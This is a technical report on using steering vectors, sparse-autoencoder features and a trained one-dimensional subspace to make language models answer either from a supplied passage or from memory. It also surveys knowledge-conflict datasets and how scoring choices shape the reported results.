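# Steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features that make a language model answer from its context or from memory

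## Two sources for an answer, and the internal states that can be edited

A large language model can answer a question from two sources. One is the text in its prompt, such as a retrieved document. The other is its weights, the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that turn a prompt into a prediction. A model can produce many facts from its weights alone. The two sources usually lead to the same answer. When they lead to different answers, the output depends on the model, on how common the fact was in the training data and, to a surprising degree, on the wording of the question. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to directly control which source the model uses by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer.

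This report uses an example from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, throughout. The prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London", followed by a question asking for the capital of France. A model can give the *context answer*, London, which the prompt supports, or the *parametric answer*, Paris, which it gives from its weights (its parameters) when it has no context. When the two differ, there is a *knowledge conflict*. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised this notion in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan, but their model still answered Germany. An answer that agrees with the supplied text, such as London or Taiwan in these examples, is *context-faithful*.

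### How a model arrives at London or Paris

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. At each token position, the model passes a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the older model GPT-2-XL, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token position into probabilities for the next token.

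So the first token of the answer comes from a single vector, the one at the end of the question. Attention has to bring "London" there from several tokens earlier, while "Paris" isn't in the prompt and has to come from the weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for the layer at which one answer becomes clearly more probable than the other. They applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, as if the network ended there, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In the model families they tested, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This method detects only what the output step can already decode, and signs of a conflict between the passage and the model's memory appear earlier. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation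 Engineering*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. From the middle layers, these could distinguish passages that contradict the model's memory from passages that agree with it.

Minder and colleagues reason that any model able to switch sources on request must at least extract an answer from memory, extract an answer from the context, and choose which to output, in some order. All the methods for selecting a source assume that this choice is represented separately in the activations. If it is, editing that representation should change the answer from London to Paris, and also switch the answer to a question about Poland, without the person making the edit having to supply either city.

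### Directions, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A vector of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and steering is easiest if "answer from the context" corresponds to a direction in that space. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the general idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction, and that an activation extending further along it contains more of the concept. The early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much stronger support for the weak version, on which some concepts are linear, than for the strong version, on which all of them are. Networks also seem to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a push along one disturbs others. Ostermann, Gurgurov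 and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, reply that steering can still work, since it needs only approximately linear structure at the place where the edit happens. The hypothesis does not guarantee that the choice of source has such structure, so this has to be tested by experiment.

Given a direction, the simplest edit is to add it. A *steering vector* $v$ is a fixed vector that the researcher adds to the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer and position while the model runs:

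$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. If $v$ points towards context answers, a positive $\alpha$ makes London more likely and a negative one makes Paris more likely. All later layers compute with the shifted vector. The weights don't change, so setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the original model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute $v$ as the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

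A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers a finer set of handles. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each dictionary entry $f_i$ is the direction of one *SAE feature*, and $z_i$ is that feature's activation on the current input, which is zero for most features. The dictionary has far more entries than $h$ has dimensions. Researchers hope that each entry represents one thing, so that an edit can change which source the model uses without changing anything else. They can raise and lower the activations of a selected group of features, as Zhao and colleagues do, or use a single $f_i$ as the steering vector $v$, which is the form of SAE steering that *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026)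 describes.

### Why a user may want either source

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of outdated memory. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained on data from before that final has learned that Argentina are the champions, and a user who puts the result in the prompt wants the model to use it instead. People usually give a model documents for this reason.

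When a document is false, the model should answer from memory instead. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, ask what happens when a third-party tool, perhaps one that attackers have hijacked, returns disinformation. A model that always answers from its context will repeat it. A single conversation can require both sources. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a user pastes in a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the text. The user then asks for criticisms of the argument, and the model should rely on what it has learned elsewhere, because the article may present a misleading claim as settled fact.

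A context-faithful answer can therefore be false. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages that contradict what a model remembers. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, where the model correctly remembered Paris. Another correctly credits Otto Preminger with producing the film *The Cardinal*, where the model wrongly remembered Martin Ransohoff. A model that follows both passages is context-faithful both times but correct only about the film. Parametric answers are not reliably true either. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, the eight models in the same study answered between 24% and 51% correctly with no document.

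Context-faithfulness, which compares a model's output with the prompt, is different from truthfulness and honesty. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguish truthfulness, which compares the output with the facts, from honesty, which compares it with what the model internally represents as true. A control that raises context-faithfulness can lower either of the others, as pushing a model towards London does.

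### What models do without any steering

Published rates of context-following run from well under half to nearly all cases. At the low end, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. On questions they had answered correctly before the swap, the models kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on the Natural Questions dataset and up to 75% after training on NewsQA. At the high end, Xie and colleagues gave eight models only passages that contradicted memory, written fluently from scratch. Among answers that matched either the passage or memory, the models kept the memorised answer in 1.7% to 15.8% of PopQA cases.

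Much of the gap comes from the quality of the passages. A passage with a swapped name still contains clues to the old one. For example, a text that calls London the capital of the USA goes on to mention the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues tested both swapped-name and coherent passages on PopQA, and models that had answered from memory when names were swapped followed the context when the passage was coherent. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect in 31 open models. Replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage raised context-following in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Passage quality is probably not the whole explanation, because the T5 models had seen many of the test questions, with their original answers, during fine-tuning, and they answered from memory most often on those questions.

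The rest of the prompt also affects which source a model uses. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. When the model had first stated its own answer in an earlier turn, the rate fell to about 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5, but hardly changed for Gemini. An explicit instruction had the largest effect. All five models in the study essentially always followed the document when told to use only that. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3) of cases. Default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do, and a plain-English instruction is a simple alternative to any method that edits activations.

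The form of the question can reverse the result. When the context contradicted a memorised capital city, the models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues gave the memorised answer about 30% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B never gave it when the prompt asked an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The study gave every model raw text, without the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect, so the difference may be smaller in normal use. Still, a figure for how often a model follows its context means little without the prompt that produced it. A low rate of memorised answers can also mean that the model has nothing to recall. The smaller models in the study could not say who wrote a given book even when the prompt contained no conflict.

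Studies disagree about which facts resist correction by the context. In the conference keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the strongest and most consistent predictor that contradicting text would fail to change an answer was that the fact changes over time or is disputed. Popularity was a weaker predictor. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered but the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata page did not. Jeripity Venkata's questions were about mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to a whole page are a crude measure of change in one fact, so both findings may hold in their own domains. If the keynote's finding holds, it is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts are the ones for which an up-to-date document should override the model's memory.

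### From activation addition to control over the source

Turner and colleagues trace steering by vector arithmetic to earlier work on word vectors and on image generators, where adding a vector produced a smile. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made an unmodified language model produce a chosen sentence, but they had to search for each vector by gradient descent. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which replaced the search with one subtraction. At the best layer, adding a vector made from the word "weddings" raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding-related words from roughly 2% to more than 90%.

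Two months later, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and divided it into reading a concept from activations and controlling it. They used sets of prompt pairs instead of a single pair, and took the main axis along which the paired activations differed. They also warned that a direction that can be used to read a concept may not be useful for controlling it. This applies to source selection, where finding a direction that detects a conflict between London and Paris does not necessarily provide a way to change the answer.

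Neither group studied the choice between context and memory, but Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did, using a different method, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 on world capitals and looked for individual attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) that promote either the context answer or the memorized one. They could raise the rate of context answers to 88% by rescaling the output of a single head. Minder and colleagues judge that this kind of edit gives only limited control in both directions, and Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

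The first controls built on SAE features and on a single direction came in late 2024. In October, Zhao and colleagues published SpARE, which edits a small set of SAE features to steer Llama and Gemma models towards either context or memory. In November, Minder and colleagues reported a trained one-dimensional subspace that does the same in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Zhao and colleagues had found that existing steering methods controlled the source poorly. They suggested that ordinary activations mix too many concepts for a clean edit, and gave this as their reason for using an SAE. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Minder and colleagues' result, because their subspace lies in ordinary activations and still controls the source. The earlier methods may have worked poorly because they computed their directions from differences between prompts, whereas Minder and colleagues trained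 theirs for the task.

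## Setting up questions where context and memory disagree, and scoring the answers

A steering method changes how often a model answers from its context rather than from memory, so its measured effect depends on which questions the researchers ask and how they score the answers. Both vary a lot between papers. In published results on the MacNoise dataset, unsteered Llama models with 8 billion parameters answer from context anywhere from 2% to 69% of the time.

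### Building a conflict item

To build a test item, a researcher first asks the model a question without a passage, such as what the capital of France is, and checks that it answers Paris. The researcher then takes a passage that supports Paris, replaces Paris with London, and asks the question again with the altered passage in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also make worked examples from unaltered passages, which show the model the answer format without indicating which source to prefer.

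The first check removes questions that the model can't answer from memory. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version, in which the model must answer the question and four paraphrases of it correctly, making a lucky guess unlikely. The paper also describes keeping only items on which the model switches to the false answer once it sees the passage. The test items can't all meet this second condition, because the unsteered model would then give the context answer nearly every time, and unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave it on only 49% of the paper's NQ-Swap items. An appendix describes the test items simply as questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, so the second condition probably applies only to the examples used to compute the steering vector.

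### The datasets

NQ-Swap applies the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024) lists the method's four kinds of replacement: another answer from the dataset, an answer of a different type, an entity chosen for its popularity, and an alias of the original answer, which creates no real conflict. In one NQ-Swap passage, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes, and in another, Kentucky is the country that borders both Belarus and Romania.

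Such answers are easy to reject, and how often a model rejects them depends on the type of answer. Longpre and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model kept the original answer more often when it was a date or number than when it was a name. When they replaced a number with text, the model kept the original number at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. How often a model answers from context on a dataset therefore depends partly on the dataset's mix of dates and names.

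MacNoise also alters retrieved passages. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the passage has "Cindy Bond" in place of Wilhelm Röntgen. But in the prompt that Lou and colleagues print, the title and first words of the passage still name Röntgen, so a model could copy the supposedly memorised answer from the prompt.

ConFiQA tests whether a model can also reason from a false statement. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, use its three subsets of 6,000 items each:

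- **Single-hop questions** need one fact. A passage names John Williams as the composer of the score for *Titanic*, where the true answer is James Horner.
- **Multi-hop questions with one false fact** need two facts. A passage correctly places the origin of the channel GB News in the United Kingdom but gives the country's currency as the Swedish krona. The question asks for the currency of the channel's country of origin.
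- **Multi-hop questions with several false facts** use a chain with more than one error. Batman originates from France, the official language of France is Irish, and the question asks for the official language of Batman's country of origin.

Fakepedia is similarly split into a base version and a multi-hop version. Minder and colleagues describe the base version as paragraphs, written by a language model, that give false answers to questions about 23 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. The multi-hop version adds a reasoning step. If, in the context, London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, the context answer to "What country is Tunis in?" is France, and the parametric answer is Tunisia. Minder and colleagues add an instruction to each item, such as "Ignore the context", so that every question-context pair has one correct answer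 from the context and another from memory. They also wrote an arithmetic version. If the prompt redefines 5 as 9, the context answer to (5 + 1)/2 is 5 and the parametric answer is 3.

### The scores

The strictest score is *exact match*, the share of outputs identical to a given answer. Zhao and colleagues report it for context answers when they steer towards the context, and for parametric answers when they steer towards memory. They also report the share of the unsteered model's parametric answers that steering converts to context answers, and the share converted in the opposite direction. Two further scores measure how many answers stay the same when they steer towards the source the model was already using.

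Exact match fails when the model replies in a full sentence. Anand and colleagues instead count the share of outputs that contain the substituted answer, $p_s$, and the share that contain the original answer, $p_o$. In the terms used here, these are context answers and parametric answers. They combine the two into a ratio that measures the model's reluctance to update its answer:

$$\text{reluctance ratio} = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

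Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, call the same quantity the memorization ratio. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a $p_s$ of 35.27% and a $p_o$ of 32.33%, so its ratio is 32.33 / (32.33 + 35.27), or 47.8%.

The ratio leaves out every output that counts towards neither answer. Here the two shares add up to 67.6%, so it omits at least 32% of outputs. On the subset with several false facts, $p_s$ is 12.47% and $p_o$ is 17.20%, so the ratio of 58% covers at most 30% of outputs. In the Batman item, for example, the unsteered model replied that France's official language is French, not Irish. Its answer followed the false claim about Batman's origin but contradicted the one about the language, so it came from neither source alone.

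The reluctance ratio can improve while the answers get worse. When Anand and colleagues steered at twice their recommended strength, the share of context answers fell from 36% without steering to 24%, and more than half of the outputs contained noticeable repetition. The ratio improved from 46% to 17% because the share of parametric answers fell even more.

Minder and colleagues use *pair accuracy*, which requires the model to succeed in both directions on the same item. For $N$ question-context pairs,

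$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i M_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the model gives the context answer when the researcher requests it, and 0 otherwise, and $M_i$ is the same for the parametric answer. A model that always copies from the passage gets every context request right and has a pair accuracy of zero. So does a model that follows instructions perfectly but knows none of the facts. Two separate success rates don't determine pair accuracy. If a model succeeds on 80% of context requests and 70% of memory requests, its pair accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on whether the failures fall on the same items.

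### What string matching misses

When asked who performed the score for *Titanic*, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that it was James Horner, "not John Williams, as mentioned in the context". A simple search for both names would count this reply towards both $p_s$ and $p_o$. Anand and colleagues exclude explicit negations from $p_s$, so they count it only as a parametric answer. Lou and colleagues sort outputs into four groups (parametric only, contextual only, both and neither) and report the first two, so this reply would fall in the "both" group and lower both reported rates. Exact match would count it as neither answer, because the full reply is not identical to either name.

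Matching also misses answers that are worded differently. One of Lou and colleagues' questions asks when the US military last drafted people, and the stored answer is 1973. The passage gave the false answer "7th century", and the model replied that it was during the Vietnam War. That reply came from memory, but matching counts it as neither a memory answer nor a context answer. A change in wording can also be mistaken for a change in the answer. In an item about the goalkeeper Kasey Keller, they present a change from "football player" to "soccer player" as a switch from context to memory. Both replies mention a goalkeeper, so only the word for the sport has changed.

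To check their string matching, Lou and colleagues had a language model label 100 outputs from each of four datasets without seeing the string-matching labels. The totals were close. On MacNoise, string matching labeled 77% of outputs parametric and 5% contextual, compared with 74% and 5% for the judging model. However, string matching found both answers in only 1% of outputs, while the judging model found both in 8%. Similar totals are also weaker evidence than agreement on individual outputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On another dataset, ParaConflict, each method found both answers in about a third of outputs, and the reported parametric and contextual rates omit all of these.

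### Why unsteered baselines differ

The table gives the results of four studies for unsteered Llama models. In cells with two figures, the first is the rate of context answers and the second is the rate of parametric answers.

| Study and model | Test items | Prompt | Scoring | MacNoise | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | No filter described | Three worked examples | Exact match | 69% / 19% | 43% / 27% |
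| Lou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Model knows the answer | No examples | Contains only one of the answers | 27% / 46% | 49% / 34% |
| Anand and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No filter described | Instruction to use the context | Contains the answer, negations excluded | Not tested | 56% / 23% |
| *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Llama-3-8B | Model ignored the altered passage | Three worked examples | Language-model judge | 2% | 0.3% |

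The rates in the last row are near zero because the key-path study keeps only questions to which the model still gave the original answer after reading the altered passage. Its baselines would be exactly zero if the judge, Qwen3-14B, were perfectly consistent. The judge is also lenient, with instructions to accept "1941" for "March 28, 1941". When Zhao and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset, MacNoise, also with three worked examples, it gave the parametric answer 19% of the time. The key-path test therefore uses roughly the hardest fifth of MacNoise.

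This selection makes gains look much larger. If a method converts 60% of Llama-3-8B's parametric answers on MacNoise to context answers and changes nothing else, its score rises from about 0% to 60% on the key-path items. On Zhao and colleagues' full set, it rises only from 69% to 81%, because just 19% of the items were available to convert. The key-path score most resembles Zhao and colleagues' conversion score, which also uses items where the unsteered model answered from memory.

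The gap between 69% and 27% is harder to explain, because the matching rule can't account for all of it. On MacNoise, 27% of Lou and colleagues' outputs contained both answers or neither. Even if all of these were really context answers, the rate would rise from 27% to only 54%.

Filtering could account for the rest. A model is more likely to follow the passage when it can't answer from memory, so removing those questions lowers the rate of context answers. If Llama-3-8B could answer 41% of the questions in Zhao and colleagues' test from memory and always followed the passage on the others, their figures would imply 46% parametric answers and about 25% context answers on that 41%. Lou and colleagues report almost exactly these rates. Their NQ-Swap results are also consistent with this explanation, with 46% context answers on easy questions and 64% on hard ones.

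But the same filter should also have lowered their overall rate on NQ-Swap, and that rate is slightly higher than Zhao and colleagues'. Something particular to MacNoise is probably also involved, and the leftover titles are a good candidate. If the true name stays in the prompt, some of the 46% of answers counted as "parametric" may have been copied from the context. Rerunning the test without the titles would show whether they are responsible.

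The models and prompts differ too. Zhao and colleagues give the model worked examples that each pair a passage with a short answer it supports, which may encourage copying, whereas Lou and colleagues give an instruction-tuned model no examples. Wording alone can have an effect this large. In their basic prompt, Anand and colleagues already tell the model to answer according to the context, and it gives 35% context answers on ConFiQA's single-hop questions. When they attribute the passage to someone called Bob and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the rate rises to 70%. The amount of evidence matters as well. On NQ-Swap, the unsteered rate rose from 49% to 74% as Lou and colleagues strengthened the contextual evidence from level 1 to level 8 of their scale.

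Comparisons between methods are therefore safest within one paper, where the methods share items, prompts and scoring. Results from different papers may not be comparable even when their baselines are similar. With Zhao and colleagues' method, Llama-3-8B answers from the context on 78% of NQ-Swap questions in their own tests, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does so on 53% in Lou and colleagues' tests, although the unsteered rates differ by only seven points. It is safer to compare conversion rates than overall rates, because conversion rates don't depend on how many answers the model already took from the context, but the comparison still requires the same model, prompt and matching rule. Pair accuracy can be compared only with pair accuracy on the same dataset, and a reluctance ratio is informative only alongside $p_s$ and $p_o$.

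## Training a one-dimensional subspace that selects the source

Minder and colleagues looked for a control that can select either source, as pair accuracy requires. They guessed that a model able to switch sources on request stores the choice as a single number, which is how far its residual stream extends along one direction. To find the direction, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey an instruction about which source to use, identified the layers that carry the instruction's effect to the end of the prompt, and trained a vector at the last of those layers. They could then delete the instruction and select the source by setting the number.

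### Teaching the model to obey the instruction

Minder and colleagues call their task *controllable context sensitivity*. Every item appears in two prompts that differ only in the instruction. In one item, the passage states that Bamako is the capital of Lima, and the model must complete the phrase "Bamako, the capital of". The correct answer is Lima after "Only consider the context in answering the query" and Mali after "Ignore the context in answering the query". Any difference between the activations at the end of the two prompts therefore comes from the instruction.

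The search needs a model that reliably follows both instructions, because a model that ignores them makes no instructed choice between context and memory for the search to find. The researchers fine-tuned on 2,048 examples with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, here only in the attention blocks. The fine-tuned model reached 95% pair accuracy on test items from the base version of Fakepedia. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached about 88% when given ten worked examples in the prompt.

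Minder and colleagues also tried expressing the request as a number, with "Context weight: 1.00" for the passage and 0 for memory. A model fine-tuned on these numbers also followed written instructions well, but a model fine-tuned on written instructions struggled with the numbers. They think this is because the instruct model had already learned to follow written instructions but had never had to interpret a bare number. To obey a request, the model therefore has to work out which source the prompt asks for and then use that source. A direction that encodes only which source to use should work however the request is worded, or with no request at all.

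### Finding where the instruction takes effect

To find the relevant layers, the researchers copied part of the activations from one run into another, a method called interchange. In the France example, the model is instructed to ignore the context in the source run and answers Paris, while in the target run it is instructed to listen to the context and answers London. The researchers repeated the target run, but replaced the outputs of some attention blocks at the last token with those from the source run. If the answer changes to Paris, the copied outputs were enough to transfer the effect of the instruction.

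They copied attention outputs because attention brings information from earlier tokens to the last one. A comparison with feed-forward blocks supported this choice. When they tried to transfer a memorised answer between runs, copying every feed-forward output at the last token raised the answer's average probability to at most 54%, while copying the attention outputs of just seven layers raised it to 86%.

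Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion sets of attention blocks to choose from. Minder and colleagues reduced this to a search whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They relied on a tool called a patchscope, which uses the model itself to translate the residual stream at an intermediate layer into probabilities for tokens, so they could see an answer forming before the output. The search has three steps:

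1. Starting from the first layer, copy the attention outputs of more and more layers until the source answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer.
2. Remove layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stays that high. The layers that remain are the *base range*.
3. If the source answer fades again before the output, add later layers at which its probability changes by more than 0.05, one at a time, until it leads the target answer by 0.3 at the output.

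The search identified layers 12 to 16 for the instruction. Copying their attention outputs switched the answer from London to Paris, and also from Paris to London when the source and target swapped roles. These layers might supply the answer itself, or only the choice of source, which later layers use to fetch the answer.

To decide between them, the researchers kept the instruction the same in both runs and varied the answer. In one test, they told both runs to use the context and changed the passage so that one run answered London and the other Rome. The context answer arrived mainly after layer 24, well after the layers that respond to the instruction. In the other test, they told both runs to ignore the context and asked one about France and the other about Italy. To transfer the parametric answer, they had to copy layers 13 to 18 and also layer 24, where the target run otherwise suppressed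 it.

So layers 12 to 16 bring in the choice to answer from the context before the context answer arrives. The order is less clear for memory, because the layers that bring in the memory answer, Paris, overlap with those that bring in the instruction. Copying the outputs of these layers might transfer part of the answer along with the choice. Layer 24 matters for both answers, since neither transferred well without it. Minder and colleagues suggest that it reads the choice and loads the matching answer. The layer numbers are approximate. For example, layers 15 to 21 together with layer 24 also transferred the memory answer.

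### Training the vector

The researchers trained their vector on the residual stream after layer 16, the last layer of the base range. Let $h$ be this residual stream at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the same space. The component of $h$ along $u$ is the single number $u^\top h$. The matrix

$$P = uu^\top$$

projects $h$ onto the line through $u$, because $Ph = (u^\top h)\,u$. Any residual stream then splits into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

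$$h = Ph + (I - P)h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The hope is that the part along $u$ contains the choice of source and the rest contains everything else, including the question and the passage.

Training repeats the interchange from the layer search, but copies only this one component. If $h_s$ is the residual stream in the source run and $h_t$ is the one in the target run, the patched state is

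$$\tilde h_t = (I - P)h_t + Ph_s = h_t + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_t)\,u$$

The target run then continues from $\tilde h_t$ through the remaining layers. If $u$ is the right direction, the run should give the answer that the source run gave. The loss measures how far it falls short over $N$ pairs of prompts:

$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde p\,(a_{s_n} \mid t_n; u, s_n)$$

Here $a_{s_n}$ is the source run's answer for pair $n$, and $\tilde p$ is the probability that the patched target run gives that answer. With the natural logarithm, a pair adds about 0.69 to the sum when this probability is 0.5, and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. Training updates only $u$, and the model's weights stay frozen. The pairs run both from context to memory and from memory to context, and include only items that the fine-tuned model answers correctly under both instructions.

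The procedure is a version of distributed alignment search, a general technique for learning which part of an activation carries a given variable. Because the subspace is one-dimensional, the edit changes only one number, along a vector shared by all the questions, so it can carry almost no information about the identity of a city.

### Replacing the second prompt with a fixed number

So far the number still comes from another run whose prompt contains the opposite instruction. To make a usable control, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and replaced the component along $u$ with a constant $c$:

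$$\tilde h = (I - P)h + c\,u = h + (c - u^\top h)\,u$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, they used a validation set to choose $c = 6$ for answers from the context and $c = −6$ for answers from memory.

For example, in three dimensions, let $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, and let $h = (5, 0, 2)$. The component of $h$ along $u$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3, so we subtract $3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$ from $h$, which leaves $(3.2, -2.4, 2)$. To request the parametric answer, we add $-6u = (-3.6, -4.8, 0)$ to this remainder, which gives $(-0.4, -7.2, 2)$. To request the context answer, we add $6u$ to the remainder, which gives $(6.8, 2.4, 2)$. The third number never changes because the third entry of $u$ is zero.

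Setting the component differs from adding a steering vector of fixed size because it puts every input at the same point along $u$, regardless of which source the model was leaning towards. In the example, the component moves from 3 to −6, a shift of −9. If it had started at −5, setting it to −6 would have shifted it by only −1, whereas adding $-9u$ would have pushed it to −14.

The right values of $c$ depend on the model. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, −5 selects the context and 5 selects memory, the reverse of Llama. The sign is arbitrary because $u$ and $-u$ give the same matrix $P$, and training can produce either. In Gemma-2 9B, the values are 150 for the context and −100 for memory, presumably because its residual stream contains much larger numbers. The values can also be more extreme than those the model produces by itself. In a plot of Llama's own components, they range from about −3 to 2, so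 a setting of 6 or −6 is well outside that range.

### How well the setting selects the answer

In the fine-tuned instruct model, the fixed setting reached a pair accuracy of 83%, against 95% with the written instruction. That is a strong result for an edit to one number at one layer and one token position.

The researchers applied the same $u$, without retraining it, to other versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The instruct model without fine-tuning scored 73% when steered with $u$, well above its score with the written instruction. The base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0% with no examples in its prompt and 88% with ten, the highest steered score in the family.

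With ten examples and a written instruction, the base model scored only 25%. It could evidently find both answers, since steering produced both on 88% of items, but it rarely used the words "Ignore the context" to choose between them. The 0% without examples is probably due to the format, because the test asks for a one-word reply inside a chat template, which a base model has not learned to give. Setting the component along $u$ can select between two answers, but the model still has to be able to answer the question.

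Minder and colleagues trained $u$ on base Fakepedia and also tested it on multi-hop questions and arithmetic. The table gives steered pair accuracy when the prompt contains no instruction.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Base Fakepedia | Multi-hop Fakepedia | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Instruct, not fine-tuned | 73% | 69% | 41% |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 88% | 81% | 35% |

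Accuracy drops by 4 to 7 points from base to multi-hop questions. On arithmetic, pair accuracy falls to roughly half its original level. Written instructions also work less well on arithmetic, and steering was competitive with or better than them across the three datasets, so steering can't be the only cause of the drop.

The procedure also worked in Gemma and Mistral. After fine-tuning, instruct versions of all three models obeyed the written instruction with a pair accuracy of 85% to 95%. The researchers trained a new $u$ for Gemma and another for Mistral, and each steered both the base model and the instruct model that had not been fine-tuned this way. The main failure was Mistral on arithmetic, where steered pair accuracy was 0% in every version they tested.

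### How far the results support a "fundamental" subspace

Minder and colleagues propose that $u$ is fundamental. They mean that different ways of learning the task within a model family should all work by setting the component along the same $u$, and that language models from other families should have a similar direction.

The transfer to the base model is good evidence that $u$ already affected the choice of source by the end of pretraining and is not a product of fine-tuning. The researchers trained $u$ in a model that had been instruction-tuned and then fine-tuned on this task. The base model had gone through neither step, yet its later layers responded to $u$ in the same way.

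The base model fine-tuned on the task is an exception. It followed written instructions with a pair accuracy of 83%, but setting the component along $u$ reached only 20%. The researchers suggest that this model's weights have moved furthest from those of the fine-tuned instruct model. But setting the same component in the base model before fine-tuning reaches 88%, so a small amount of fine-tuning was apparently enough to make $u$ nearly useless. The fine-tuned base model may select its source somewhere else, in which case not every way of learning the task uses $u$. It may also use a slightly rotated direction, or need settings other than 6 and −6. Training a new vector in that model and measuring its angle to $u$ would help distinguish these explanations.

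The evidence across families is weaker. The axes of Llama's and Gemma's residual streams don't correspond, so $u$ can't be transferred between them, and the researchers had to repeat the search and the training in each family. The procedure found a working direction in three families of similar size and design. This isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because training can sometimes create an effect in a direction that the model doesn't use to store the choice.

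*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose that the residual stream has two numbers. The first is 1 when the instruction is to answer from memory and −1 when it is to answer from the context, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in all normal runs, but later layers would output the memorised answer if it rose to 1. Neither number therefore controls the source in normal runs. Let $u$ point halfway between the two axes, at about (0.71, 0.71). Copying the component along $u$ from a memory run, (1, 0), into a context run, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model outputs the memorised answer through a pathway that it never uses in normal runs.

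The loss that Minder and colleagues minimise may encourage something like this. It falls as the requested answer becomes more probable, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patched run behaves like the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied directions trained with this kind of loss, both their own and other researchers', on tasks such as grammatical agreement and the sentiment of film reviews. Copying one trained direction often changed the output more than copying the entire state did, and on one benchmark the effect was typically two to three times as large.

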